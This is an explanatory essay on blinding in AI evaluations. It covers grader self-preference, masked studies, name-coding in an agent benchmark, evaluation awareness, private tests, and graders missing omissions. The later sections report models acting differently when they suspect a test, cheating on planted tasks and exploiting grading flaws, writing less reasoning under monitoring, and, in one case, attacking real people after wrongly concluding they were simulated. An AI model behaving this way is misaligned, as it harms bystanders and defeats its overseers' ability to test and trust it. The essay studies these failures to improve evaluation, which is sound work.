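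The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures. Its lead was larger among physicians who already had an account, though it also led among those who didn't. Existing users may have recognised its answers or been used to answers of that kind, and hiding the name prevents neither. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions, which came from its own users, and sent out the survey. Blinding the physicians doesn't address either of these.

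The physicians had ranked GPT-5.5's answers last on every measure. When the same models graded the masked answers, GPT-5.5 rated its own far more highly than the physicians had. A preference for short answers could produce this result even if GPT-5.5 did not recognize its own answers.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to disguise the writing style itself. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, explained their choices and then compared their answers with other models'. Models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they could recognize those answers as theirs (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words of a model's answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and self-preference. Human raters who checked 500 examples found no difference in quality, so the replacement apparently worked by disguising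 the author.

Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which each grader rewrote its competitor's answer so that both answers had the grader's style. Recognition and self-preference went up instead of down. Once style no longer distinguished the answers, the graders seem to have picked the one they agreed with. No rewording can fix this, because a grader has to rely on what it believes is correct. The reading-test results from Roytburg and colleagues in the table come from a repeat of this experiment, and they also suggest that much of the apparent self-preference came from mistaken beliefs about which answer was correct.

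### A blinded study of psychiatric interviews

The blinding in Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, is closer to that of a clinical trial. The researchers wanted to know whether training in simulated interviews had made a language model better at a patient's first psychiatric interview. They compared the trained model with the model they had started from:

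1. They gave both models the same instructions and tools, so that only the training differed.
2. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in text conversations. For each of 60 scenarios, the same psychiatrist played the same patient with both models, without knowing which was which.
3. The researchers removed identifying details from the transcripts.
4. Fifteen other psychiatrists, also blinded, scored the transcripts and the models' diagnoses.
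5. The researchers compared the two scores within each scenario.

The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios, but the length of the transcripts was still a strong clue to which model had produced them. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per conversation, while the original model took a median of 8 and never more than 17. Anyone who expected training to make the model more thorough could usually have guessed which model's transcript they were reading.

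As with guess tests in drug trials, a correct guess here would be hard to interpret. A longer interview collects more information, and the trained model improved most at taking the patient's history, so the length that hints at the source is also part of the improvement. Shortening the transcripts would have hidden the source but removed the work the psychiatrists were there to judge.

The team also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score simulated interviews, although both models under test were Gemini models. Any bias towards Gemini models would have raised both models' scores, so it should largely cancel out in this comparison. A grader from OpenAI also gave the trained model higher scores.

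Evaluators also run trials that compare people rather than models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with everyone else's. It groups the guidelines under five principles, which cover questions such as whether the outcome measures the intended skill and whether access to AI caused the difference. For new causal claims, it sets the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

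Participants in these trials generally know whether they have access to the AI, so the assessor is often the only person researchers can blind, as in trials of talking therapies. Blinding the assessor would not solve two of the problems the guidelines describe. People in the control group may use AI without permission, which makes the groups more alike. AI can also raise scores by making work longer or more fluent, and a blinded assessor may reward these qualities without noticing that they came from AI.

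### The information that masking removes

Masking can hide information that graders need. Two-thirds of the physicians in Feng and colleagues' comparison saw answers without citations but still had to rate the quality of the sources, the measure on which OpenEvidence had its largest lead. They could have relied on studies mentioned in the text but could not have checked the references. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers also agreed little more than chance would predict about which was easier to verify.

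In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) measured what is lost by hiding the names in an agent's questions, rather than the author of its answers. Claude Opus 5 had to predict whether drug programmes would progress beyond mid-stage trials. Each of the 286 questions named a gene and a disease and included a file of genetic evidence.

| Names | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | 0.783 |
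| Replaced with codes | Shown | 0.531 |
| Shown | Removed | 0.836 |

Without the names, the agent did little better than the 0.521 it would have scored by always choosing the more common outcome. One likely reason is that the names had let it remember what happened. When Brilli and Georgila asked it to recall the recorded outcome instead of predicting it, 94% of its substantive answers matched its predictions. To the extent that the agent had been relying on memory, the codes removed an unfair advantage.

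But the codes also removed legitimate information, because an agent that can't identify a gene can't use what it knows about that gene's role in the body. Brilli and Georgila tried describing each gene's function instead of naming it. This preserved some of the biological information, but a model could identify the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions, compared with 2 of 72 questions that used codes.

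Hiding names can lower an agent's accuracy, depending on what other information the agent has. On a set of 96 questions about scientific papers, Brilli and Georgila found that accuracy was 0.990 with or without the names when the agent had the full relevant passage. When they blacked out everything in the passage except the names, accuracy was 0.531, and it fell to 0.396 when they hid the names too.

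### Agents that suspect a test

Developers also want to know how an agent behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Such tests get harder to arrange as models get better at recognising them. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such changes as a problem for oversight. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

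To find out whether a model can tell tests from real use, evaluators need to know how often it raises the possibility of a test in each. A model that does so in 96% of tests might also do so in 96% of ordinary tasks, in which case it would be no better at detecting tests than a trial participant who always guesses "treated" is at detecting treatment.

They also need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic has looked for signs of this in its models' internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

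*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The line might have reminded the model to behave well rather than convinced it that it was in a test, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

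Suppose, for illustration, that a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't.

| How often the model suspects a test | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time in tests | 9.7% |
| 20% of the time in real use | 28.6% |
| 90% of the time in real use | 9.7% |

The test gives the right answer only if the model is as suspicious in real use as it is in tests. peralice's other results suggest that it may not be. Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of attempts across a benchmark of planted opportunities, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it exploited accidental flaws in the grading of an ordinary programming task.

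Models can also make the opposite mistake. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the situation is simulated.

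Telling a model how evaluators will check its work can also affect the evidence. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. A model may also sometimes suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning, since recent models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Private and changing tests

A private test keeps its questions and answers out of public view, so models can't have learned them in training and agents can't look them up. In Brilli and Georgila's benchmark, Claude Opus 5's accuracy when given no evidence shows how much public records can inflate a score. Changing the test regularly serves the same purpose. Pombal and colleagues, for example, used only programming problems that appeared after early January 2025. This works until developers train new models on data that include those problems.

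Keeping the scoring method secret also has a drawback. In July 2026, uncertainty about the scorer made OpenAI's agents hesitate to cheat, but it also gave them a reason to attack outside systems.

Even if nobody leaks a question, a private test loses value as developers act on its results. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 private cases, and every version would get 70% right in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 79% on average, purely by chance. A team that releases this version because of its score should still expect it to get only 70% of new cases right.

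In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn that a sealed set of cases stops being independent once its results guide revisions, even if the cases are rotated. New cases may share a format and a grader with the old ones, so a system tuned to that format and grader can keep scoring well without improving. They recommend basing release decisions on cases that were not used to choose the system, or following a preset plan that limits how much developers learn from repeated tests. The assessors should not know which system they are judging or what score an AI grader gave it.

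### Errors that a blinded grader still misses

A grader who doesn't know the author can still accept a bad answer, as human raters did when they approved convincing but wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI-written note of a medical consultation that looks correct but leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In research they cite, model graders of eight designs were good at detecting false additions but only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. In another evaluation, of a pediatric decision-support system, model graders passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

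Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In the children's medicine evaluation, the graders agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and panels of graders matched the physicians' judgements no better than the best single grader.

Catching an omission requires comparing the answer with something outside it. The graders of medical notes missed omissions even when instructed to check for completeness. They did better, though still imperfectly, when they searched the note for each fact in the consultation transcript.
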